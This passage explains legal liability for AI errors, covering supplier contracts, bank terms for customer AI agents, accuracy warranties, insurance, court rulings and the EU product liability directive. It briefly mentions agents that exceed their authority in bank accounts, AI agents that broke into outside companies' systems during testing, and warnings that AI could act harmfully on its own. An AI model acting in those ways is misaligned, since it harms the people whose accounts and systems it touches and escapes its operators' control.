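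Goodfire's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers its other hosted software and tools, has almost the same disclaimer, indemnity and cap as the Silico terms. In its support and warranty clauses, Goodfire does not promise workmanlike services, and it commits to a particular level of support only if the order form requires it.

### Other suppliers' terms

Goodfire's liability limits are ordinary for the software industry. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers' agreements typically exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap total liability at the fees the customer has paid or, in some cases, owes.

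Goodfire's indemnity covers only the platform, but the large model developers have gone further on copyright. In the last four months of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' outputs. These promises can protect a customer whose chatbot copies a newspaper article, but not one whose chatbot invents a drug dose. The distinction makes some commercial sense, because copyright claims come from a limited set of owners and developers can reduce the risk with filters and licences, whereas a wrong answer can cause almost any kind of loss.

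Suppliers generally warn about accuracy instead of promising it. Anthropic warns in its consumer terms, as quoted by the contract tracker ConductAtlas, that outputs may contain "material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate" because they are detailed or specific. Its terms for schools include a clause on the limitations of outputs that gives responsibilities to the school and covers notice to its users.

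Companies that build products on such models often add their own disclaimers. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* collects examples. Nasdaq makes customers of one of its services responsible for verifying AI-generated content before they use it. The legal publisher LexisNexis disclaims liability for harm from relying on AI output that draws on the open web. PromptArmor chose the clauses to illustrate the problem, so the collection can't show what share of AI contracts contain such disclaimers.

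### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the US has to disclose the main risks to its business. Anthropic did this in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. As Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), 93 of the filing's 335 pages concern risks.

Anthropic warned that its safeguards could fail to prevent misuse, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that AI could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models and make them safe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the company's statement that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity.

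These passages concern severe harm rather than everyday mistakes such as a wrong dose. As risk warnings, they make it harder for shareholders to complain later that the company hid a danger, but unlike a warranty, they give customers no right to compensation. The warnings help explain the customer contracts, since a company that tells investors its safeguards may fail has good reason not to promise customers that they will work.

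### Banks and customers' agents

An AI agent that acts on a customer's behalf can cause a loss for a company that did not choose it. US banks are now writing terms for this case. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* define an agent as any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action for someone. The terms hold the user responsible if the agent misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The agent must also identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. The bank can block it at any time.

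If a customer tells an agent to pay a plumber $450 and it pays $4,500, the customer is responsible for the extra $4,050 under these terms. The customer could try to recover it from the agent's supplier, but if the subscription costs $20 a month and the supplier caps its liability at a year's fees, the supplier would owe at most $240. Unless the plumber returns the money, the customer loses at least $3,810. JPMorgan Chase accepts that its terms do not reduce its legal obligations to clients, so the law may still protect some customers.

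Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankerna* that they also hold customers responsible for what their agents do in their accounts, even when the agent makes a mistake. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported similar warnings from Citi and Bank of America.

The banks have practical reasons for this. In October, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that unvetted agents were already accessing US bank accounts. A bank cannot inspect the model behind an outside agent, and it may not be able to tell a mistaken payment from an intended one. Faridi (2026) reports in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that month that the bank would not let just any outside agent into accounts.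 However, the customer usually can't inspect the model either. As Colliander notes, the banks are also building their own AI assistants, so strict terms for outside agents may help them commercially.

### Why suppliers disclaim accuracy

Suppliers of general tools can't foresee how customers will use them. Goodfire doesn't choose the customer's model, the edit or the questions that parents ask, and it can't stop the customer from releasing an edited model without testing it. If Goodfire promised that every result would be accurate, it would be responsible for all these decisions, and the customer would have less reason to test the model carefully.

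"Accurate" is also too vague for a contract unless the parties agree what to check answers against.

Another reason suppliers cap their liability is that one error can affect many customers at once. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 customers that each pay $200,000 a year, for total revenue of $200 million. If each customer had an independent 1% chance of a $3 million claim each year, the supplier could expect about ten claims a year, costing $30 million. It could cover that by charging each customer another $30,000 a year. But if one faulty update led to a $3 million claim from each of 100 customers, the claims would total $300 million in one year. If the supplier's liability to each customer were capped at a year's fees, it would owe those customers at most $20 million.

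The calculation also depends on the 1% figure, which a supplier may not be able to estimate well. Tests on ordinary questions provide an upper limit on the error rate, but the supplier would also need to know how often errors lead to claims and how large those claims are.

### Buyers' objections

Suppliers' standard terms generally exclude the losses that a customer is most likely to suffer, as Clifford Chance points out about AI agents. A faulty agent could reduce the customer's profits by mispricing a product, or destroy its data by deleting a database. It could also disrupt the customer's business or drive away the people who buy from it. A customer with a valid claim may therefore recover little.

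Buyers can also object that the supplier can often do more to prevent the error. Unlike the pharmacy, the chatbot company can examine the model's internals, and it would have more reason to do so if it owed more when the chatbot gave a wrong dose. This objection is weaker against Goodfire, whose customers control their own models and can test them before release, though it is stronger when Goodfire's own engineers do the editing.

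Another complaint is that a supplier may advertise benchmark results and then disclaim any particular result in its contract. A buyer that cannot repeat the test has to trust the result, and bears the loss if the model does worse in use.

Both sides' arguments are compatible with sharing the loss. Suppliers have good reasons to refuse an unlimited promise about open-ended use, but those reasons are much weaker for a narrow task that both parties can test, such as giving the dose stated in the leaflet for each of 40 medicines.

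### Writing an accuracy warranty

For a narrow task, a buyer can negotiate a warranty with a defined measure, a test and a remedy. The chatbot company might ask Goodfire to include this in the order form:

"For twelve months after delivery, the edited model will give the leaflet's dose in at least 98% of answers to dosing questions. Each quarter, two pharmacists will judge its answers to 1,500 questions drawn at random from that quarter's conversations. If more than 30 answers are wrong, Goodfire will correct the model within 30 days or refund a quarter of the annual fee."

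The measure has to specify how the pharmacists score an answer. If the clause promised only a "98% edit success rate", Goodfire could meet it using the kind of test that supplies the model with the right words, while parents still saw wrong doses. A warranty for a probe should state how many errors the probe must catch and how many false alarms it may raise, since a high AUC guarantees neither.

Testing on random questions from recent conversations is better than testing on a fixed list, because a supplier could adjust the model to a list it knew in advance. It also shows whether performance has changed as parents ask about new products. The supplier then takes on the risk of distribution shift, so it may ask to exclude medicines that the pharmacy adds after delivery, or to charge more for covering them.

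Chance also affects who passes the test:

| True error rate | Average number wrong in 1,500 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 30 | about 55% |
| 3% | 45 | about 1% |

A model that exactly meets the promised standard would fail the test almost half the time. A cautious supplier would therefore promise 98% only if it believed the true figure was closer to 99%. With fewer questions, both sides would face a greater risk of an unfair result due to chance.

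The clause should also name the model version and state what happens if someone changes the model. If the chatbot company adds its own steering vector after delivery, Goodfire could fairly argue that it no longer controls the result. Goodfire may also update Silico during the contract, as long as the update doesn't materially reduce the core functions the customer bought. If the probe depends on a function that changes, the parties need to test the probe again.

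Finally, the value of the promise depends on the remedy. A quarter of a $200,000 fee is $50,000, which is useful as an incentive but covers less than 2% of a $3 million claim. The order form prevails only on matters it covers, so a warranty that doesn't mention the cap would probably leave it in place. If the chatbot company wants protection against injury claims, the order form should state that the warranty applies despite the general disclaimer, that payments to injured people are a direct loss, and that a higher cap applies to them. Goodfire would probably charge for these terms or refuse them.

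### Insurance for model errors

A customer or supplier can also pay an insurer to take on part of the risk. Liability insurance covers valid claims against the policyholder, while performance insurance pays when a model does worse than a level stated in the policy. Performance insurance works much like the negotiated warranty, except that the insurer pays. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, and suppliers can use its cover to back promises to their customers. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform below expectations.

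Suppose a performance policy pays the chatbot company $500,000 if more than 2% of answers are wrong in an annual test. If the insurer puts the chance of this at 4%, the average payout is

0.04 × $500,000 = $20,000 a year

The insurer then adds its costs, a profit margin and an allowance for the possibility that the 4% estimate is too low. It can base that estimate on a statistical bound from tests of the model. An explanation of a few circuits is harder to turn into a price, because it doesn't show how often the rest of the model fails. Internal evidence could help if it predicted which models would get worse after an update, but the insurer would need claims data to confirm those predictions.

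Performance insurance is quick to settle because nobody has to prove carelessness, but the payout may not match the loss. If the chatbot answers 40,000 dosing questions a month and gets 1% wrong, it comfortably passes the test but still gives 400 wrong answers a month. One of those answers could lead to the $3 million claim, and the policy would pay nothing. In another year the chatbot might fail the test without harming anyone, and the company would receive $500,000.

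The chatbot company therefore also needs liability cover, and it has to read the policy closely. Many businesses have relied on general policies that did not mention AI, and insurers have begun to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. With such an exclusion, a general liability policy that would cover a pharmacist carelessly telling a parent the wrong dose might not cover a chatbot giving the same wrong dose.

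Insurers, like suppliers, worry about many claims arriving at once. One flaw in a widely used model can affect all its users on the same day, whereas a house fire rarely affects policyholders in another city. Anthropic warns in its share-offering document that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insuring a single pharmacy against wrong doses from its chatbot is much easier, since the insurer can test the chatbot, limit the payout and name the version it covers.

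If the chatbot company's policy has an AI exclusion and its contract with Goodfire has the standard cap, it again bears at least $2.8 million of the $3 million claim. Before releasing the edited model, the company can ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers injuries caused by the chatbot's answers.

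## Where the law overrides the contract

A contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it, a rule that lawyers in English-speaking countries call privity. Goodfire's cap limits what the chatbot company can recover from Goodfire, but the injured child's family never agreed to it. The family can sue any company in the chain for their whole loss if the law makes that company responsible. Privity also means that if Goodfire had promised 98% accuracy in the order form, normally only the chatbot company, not the family, could enforce the promise.

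Outsiders therefore rely on duties that exist without any contract. In a negligence claim, the family has to show that a company owed the child reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. In a product liability claim, it has to show that a defective product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

The pharmacy could ask parents to accept terms of use before they chat, which would create a contract with them. The law limits what such terms can do. In the UK, for example, a business cannot use a consumer contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

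### A refund that the chatbot invented

The best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, was a dispute over a few hundred dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt took the flight and applied, and Air Canada refused his application.

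In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. It also cited its terms and conditions, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

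Moffatt had to show that he had relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal found his behaviour consistent with that, because he had looked into bereavement fares and then pursued the partial refund the chatbot had described. The German law firm Kanzlei Dr. Bahr quotes this passage. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

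A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but a higher court in Germany has since rejected a similar defence. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot told visitors that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they did not hold (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). A consumer association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

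Both businesses had put the chatbot on their own websites. By this reasoning, a pharmacy would be responsible to parents for its chatbot's statements even though another company built the software and the pharmacy cannot inspect it.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes a January search for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices and tied the publishers to companies with which they had no connection. Its first cited source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

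The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they also used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

In court, Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically. Under earlier rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine is liable for the pages it lists only once someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court decided that this protection did not apply, for several reasons:

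- The overview evaluated the results in its own words and with its own structure, including advice on what to do about the alleged scam.
- It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would answer for the rest.
- Google could check an overview by comparing it with the pages it was based on, without contacting their authors.
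- People can use the internet without AI Overviews, whereas they could hardly do so without search engines.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview made sense by itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable.

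The court prohibited most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and made Google pay 80% of the costs. It refused to prohibit two others, including the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, which it did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The publishers had asked for an injunction, so they received no compensation. Under the German rule the court applied, they did not have to show that Google was at fault.

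### Why a changed answer was not enough

Google's last defence, the most relevant to model editing, was that the disputed text no longer appeared after a revision through machine learning. The court accepted that the overviews had changed but still saw a risk of repetition. Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared, and by its own account its algorithms might produce them again.

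A supplier that used a knowledge edit or unlearning to remove a false claim could likewise show that the claim had not appeared in 3,000 tests, but not that it never would. In German law, a promise backed by a penalty can settle the matter where a technical fix does not, because the injured party can enforce the promise.

The check that the court expected of Google compares an answer with its sources, so it doesn't require access to the model's activations. It could still be demanding. An analysis cited in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) found that 91% of AI Overviews' answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. A filter that required support from the sources would therefore remove many true answers along with the false ones.

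### Appeals and a contrary ruling

Google told Reuters on 12 June that it would appeal the Munich ruling, and described the case as concerning "specific and narrow errors" (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). German law does not allow cases about preliminary injunctions to reach the Federal Court of Justice, so the Munich case can go only one level higher. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the Hamm case in June as not final, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court.

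In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) groups rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm with Munich's and sees German courts converging on the same answer. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle. It dismissed the claim because the overview turned out not to be false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

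A Berlin court disagreed with the Munich court within days. On 1 June it rejected a perfume company's trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the court reasoned that users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites and that the operator provides only the technical framework. The firm finds this closer to how AI search works and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead to overly restrictive filtering.

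That view is most convincing when a summary repeats what its sources contain. It is less convincing for the Munich overview, where the damaging connection appeared in none of the sources and no other author could be held responsible for it.

More recently, the regional court in Aachen also ruled against Google, issuing a preliminary injunction against false answers from AI Mode, another search feature (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). AI Mode had attributed a criminal conviction and several employment disputes to a doctor when they concerned a different former professor. Google had declined to act on the doctor's complaint.

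### Two cases in the United States

American courts have given more weight to warnings. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had quickly realised the accusation was false. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters had not shown any loss.

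The Georgia case differs from the Munich case partly in its facts. The journalist did not believe or publish the claim, while Google displayed its overview to anyone who made the search. But the Georgia court also treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as a defence, and those efforts would not have helped in Munich, where fault was irrelevant.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother claimed that the company's chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on whether the app was defective.

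### Software as a product in the EU

From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for that product's defects.

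Under the directive, both the developer of an AI agent and a company that sells it under its own brand count as manufacturers (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). A pharmacy that presents a chatbot as its own could therefore be liable alongside the company that made it. The family could claim the full amount from either.

The directive compensates only people, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? |
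|---|---|
| A child needs hospital treatment after a wrong dose | Yes |
| A user suffers a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| A faulty agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent pays a plumber $4,500 instead of $450 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A chatbot's errors drive away a pharmacy's customers | No, because the loss is purely financial and the pharmacy is a company |
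| An AI summary damages a publisher's reputation | No |

Moffatt could not have used the directive to recover his lost refund, and the Munich publishers could not have used it for their losses either. People and companies with such losses still have to rely on contract law, negligence or another national rule.

### Is a wrong answer a defect?

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A chatbot that tells parents to give twice the safe dose seems to fit, but the directive's introductory text says that information is not a product. Under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2021 that wrong advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader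 who followed the advice was hurt.

A manufacturer could argue that its chatbot is like the newspaper because the software works and only the information is wrong. The family could answer that a newspaper only carries an author's advice, while the chatbot's software generates each answer, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The family's argument is probably stronger for a chatbot that a pharmacy offers specifically for questions about medicines, because that product's purpose is to give safe answers. The Florida judge's distinction between an app's design and the ideas in its conversations raises the same problem. No court has yet had to resolve it under the new directive.

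### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Proving all three for a language model could be almost impossible without help, so the directive helps in several ways.

If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate and take trade secrets into account. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which a file of a million activations would hardly be.

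The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these applies:

1. The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

Once the family has established the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, such as an overdose after a doubled dose.

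A further presumption applies if the company has disclosed its records but technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove its case. The family then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and says that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to use this rule. The company may rebut any of the presumptions, but to do so it may need an explanation that current interpretability tools cannot provide.

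In most member states, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence would rarely excuse a chatbot that gives a wrong dose, because a pharmacist can discover the error by asking it. It might apply to a hidden trigger that no known method could find. As interpretability improves, the defence covers fewer cases, because it depends on what the best available knowledge could have revealed, not on what the company chose to examine.

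A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, but contracts between companies still affect who bears the cost. A manufacturer that has paid compensation can try to recover the money from the supplier of a faulty component, though their contract may cap the amount. The directive explicitly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek recovery from a small company that supplied defective software.

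### When an edit makes someone a manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes its manufacturer under the directive. Where product safety rules do not set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

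Suppose a pharmacy downloads a commercially supplied open model and uses a knowledge edit to change the syrup's dose from 10 ml to 5 ml. If nothing else changes, the edit reduces the risk, so it should not count. If the edit also doubles the model's dose for the sugar-free version, it increases the risk. The pharmacy could still argue that one altered fact does not change the model's overall performance, or that the developer expected customers to make such edits. A family could reply that giving doses is this chatbot's purpose. Either reading is possible until a court decides.

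Further training that removes a model's safeguards is a clearer case, because it changes the model's general behavior and adds an obvious hazard. The experiments on unlearning showed that a company might remove safeguards by accident while adapting the model's style.

A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This makes sense for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but an edit to a model's weights is harder to separate from the rest of the model because one matrix is used for many facts. Locality scores would be relevant evidence, but the best test would be to ask the original model the same question. If it also gives the wrong dose, the edit probably didn't cause the error.

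### Who becomes the provider of a modified model

The EU's AI Act has its own rules on modification, with a different purpose. It places duties such as technical documentation on the provider of a general-purpose model. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself. The main indication is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

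computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original training

Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³. The CrispEdit method made 3,000 edits to the chat version of this model in four minutes. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can do at most 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time, a millionth of the threshold. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification.

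A knowledge edit is very unlikely to make a pharmacy the provider of a model under these guidelines, but it could make the pharmacy a manufacturer under the directive. The Commission's test uses the amount of computing involved, which is easy to calculate, so companies can know in advance whether they meet it. Checking only that threshold does not rule out liability for injuries, because the directive's test concerns risk and an edit that takes seconds can be dangerous.

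### The dispute over a separate AI liability law

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. It could have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*).

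Incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during testing have reopened the debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that people hold the maker responsible when a phone charger explodes, and wanted a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also presented the Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

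The AI Act can make accidents less likely, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. But the Act does little to help people get compensation. The Munich court considered whether the publishers' claim fell under the Act and found that they could only use it to complain to a supervisory authority. Van Sparrentak's comparison is also incomplete, because the new product liability rules already treat software much like a charger. A revived directive could help with the losses those rules leave out, such as a company's costs when an agent damages its systems.

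The UK is no longer bound by EU directives, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written under the old EU rules. It is unclear whether the Act treats software supplied without a physical object as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, has been reviewing whether the Act suits software and AI. Until Parliament changes the Act, a British family harmed by a chatbot's answer may have to prove negligence, while a French family would not have to.

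### Accuracy claims that create liability

A company can also be liable for misleading claims about its model's accuracy, even if nobody is hurt. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. At least four large Texas hospitals gave it patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

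The parties settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but for five years it must either explain any such measure and its calculation or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses.

A company would need 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe errors to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Clinicians would need 50,000 hours to review them at ten minutes each. The company would also have to define "severe", since a narrow definition can lower the rate without making any summary safer.

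The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, later brought a similar case against Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on ordinary text, because its developers had built it mainly for academic writing. An order that became final in August 2025 bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

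Neither case required a customer to prove an injury or a broken warranty, so a disclaimer in the contract would not have been a complete defense. The allegation against Workado was essentially about distribution shift. Sellers of editing tools face a similar risk, because older tests overstated how well knowledge edits work. A seller that advertised a score from such a test without explaining the test could mislead its customers, even if it copied the score correctly from a published paper.

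### Interpretability records in court

The tribunal in Moffatt's case and the court in Munich compared what the software wrote with other documents. Neither relied on evidence from inside a model. Such evidence would matter more where a claimant has to prove carelessness or the cause of an error.

Interpretability records could help either side. If the pharmacy's supplier had a probe that flagged the 10 ml answer, and nobody had connected the alarm to anything, the record would suggest that the supplier could have prevented the injury. A report that a component confused children's ages would be worse for a supplier that had released the model anyway. But records of careful tests before release could help show reasonable care. They could also show that the fault appeared only after a customer had added its own steering vector.

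To prove that an edit caused the error, an expert might not need to interpret the model at all. If the supplier has kept both versions, the expert can ask each the parent's exact question many times. Let p₀ be the share of wrong answers before the edit and p₁ the share after it. If the edit only ever added errors, the chance that it was responsible for a particular wrong answer is

1 − p₀ ÷ p₁

Suppose the original model gives the wrong answer, 10 ml, in 4 of 200 attempts and the edited model gives it in 150. The probability that the edit caused the error is then 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.75, or about 97%. Many civil courts ask whether a cause is more likely than not, and the edit meets that standard here if it more than doubled the error rate. The test works only if the supplier saved the old weights and the full conversation, including any hidden instructions.

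An explanation of the mechanism would be easier to challenge. US federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and may consider its known error rate and whether other experts accept it. A lawyer could point out that natural language autoencoders often invent details, or that researchers twice revised their account of a tiny network. An intervention would withstand a challenge better because the other side's expert could repeat it, for example by checking that switching off one component removes the wrong dose and switching it back on restores it.

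Companies might respond by examining their models less, to avoid creating awkward records. That could count against them in a negligence case if other suppliers routinely run such checks. Under the directive, a company with no records to disclose would also have little evidence to rebut a presumption that its chatbot was defective.
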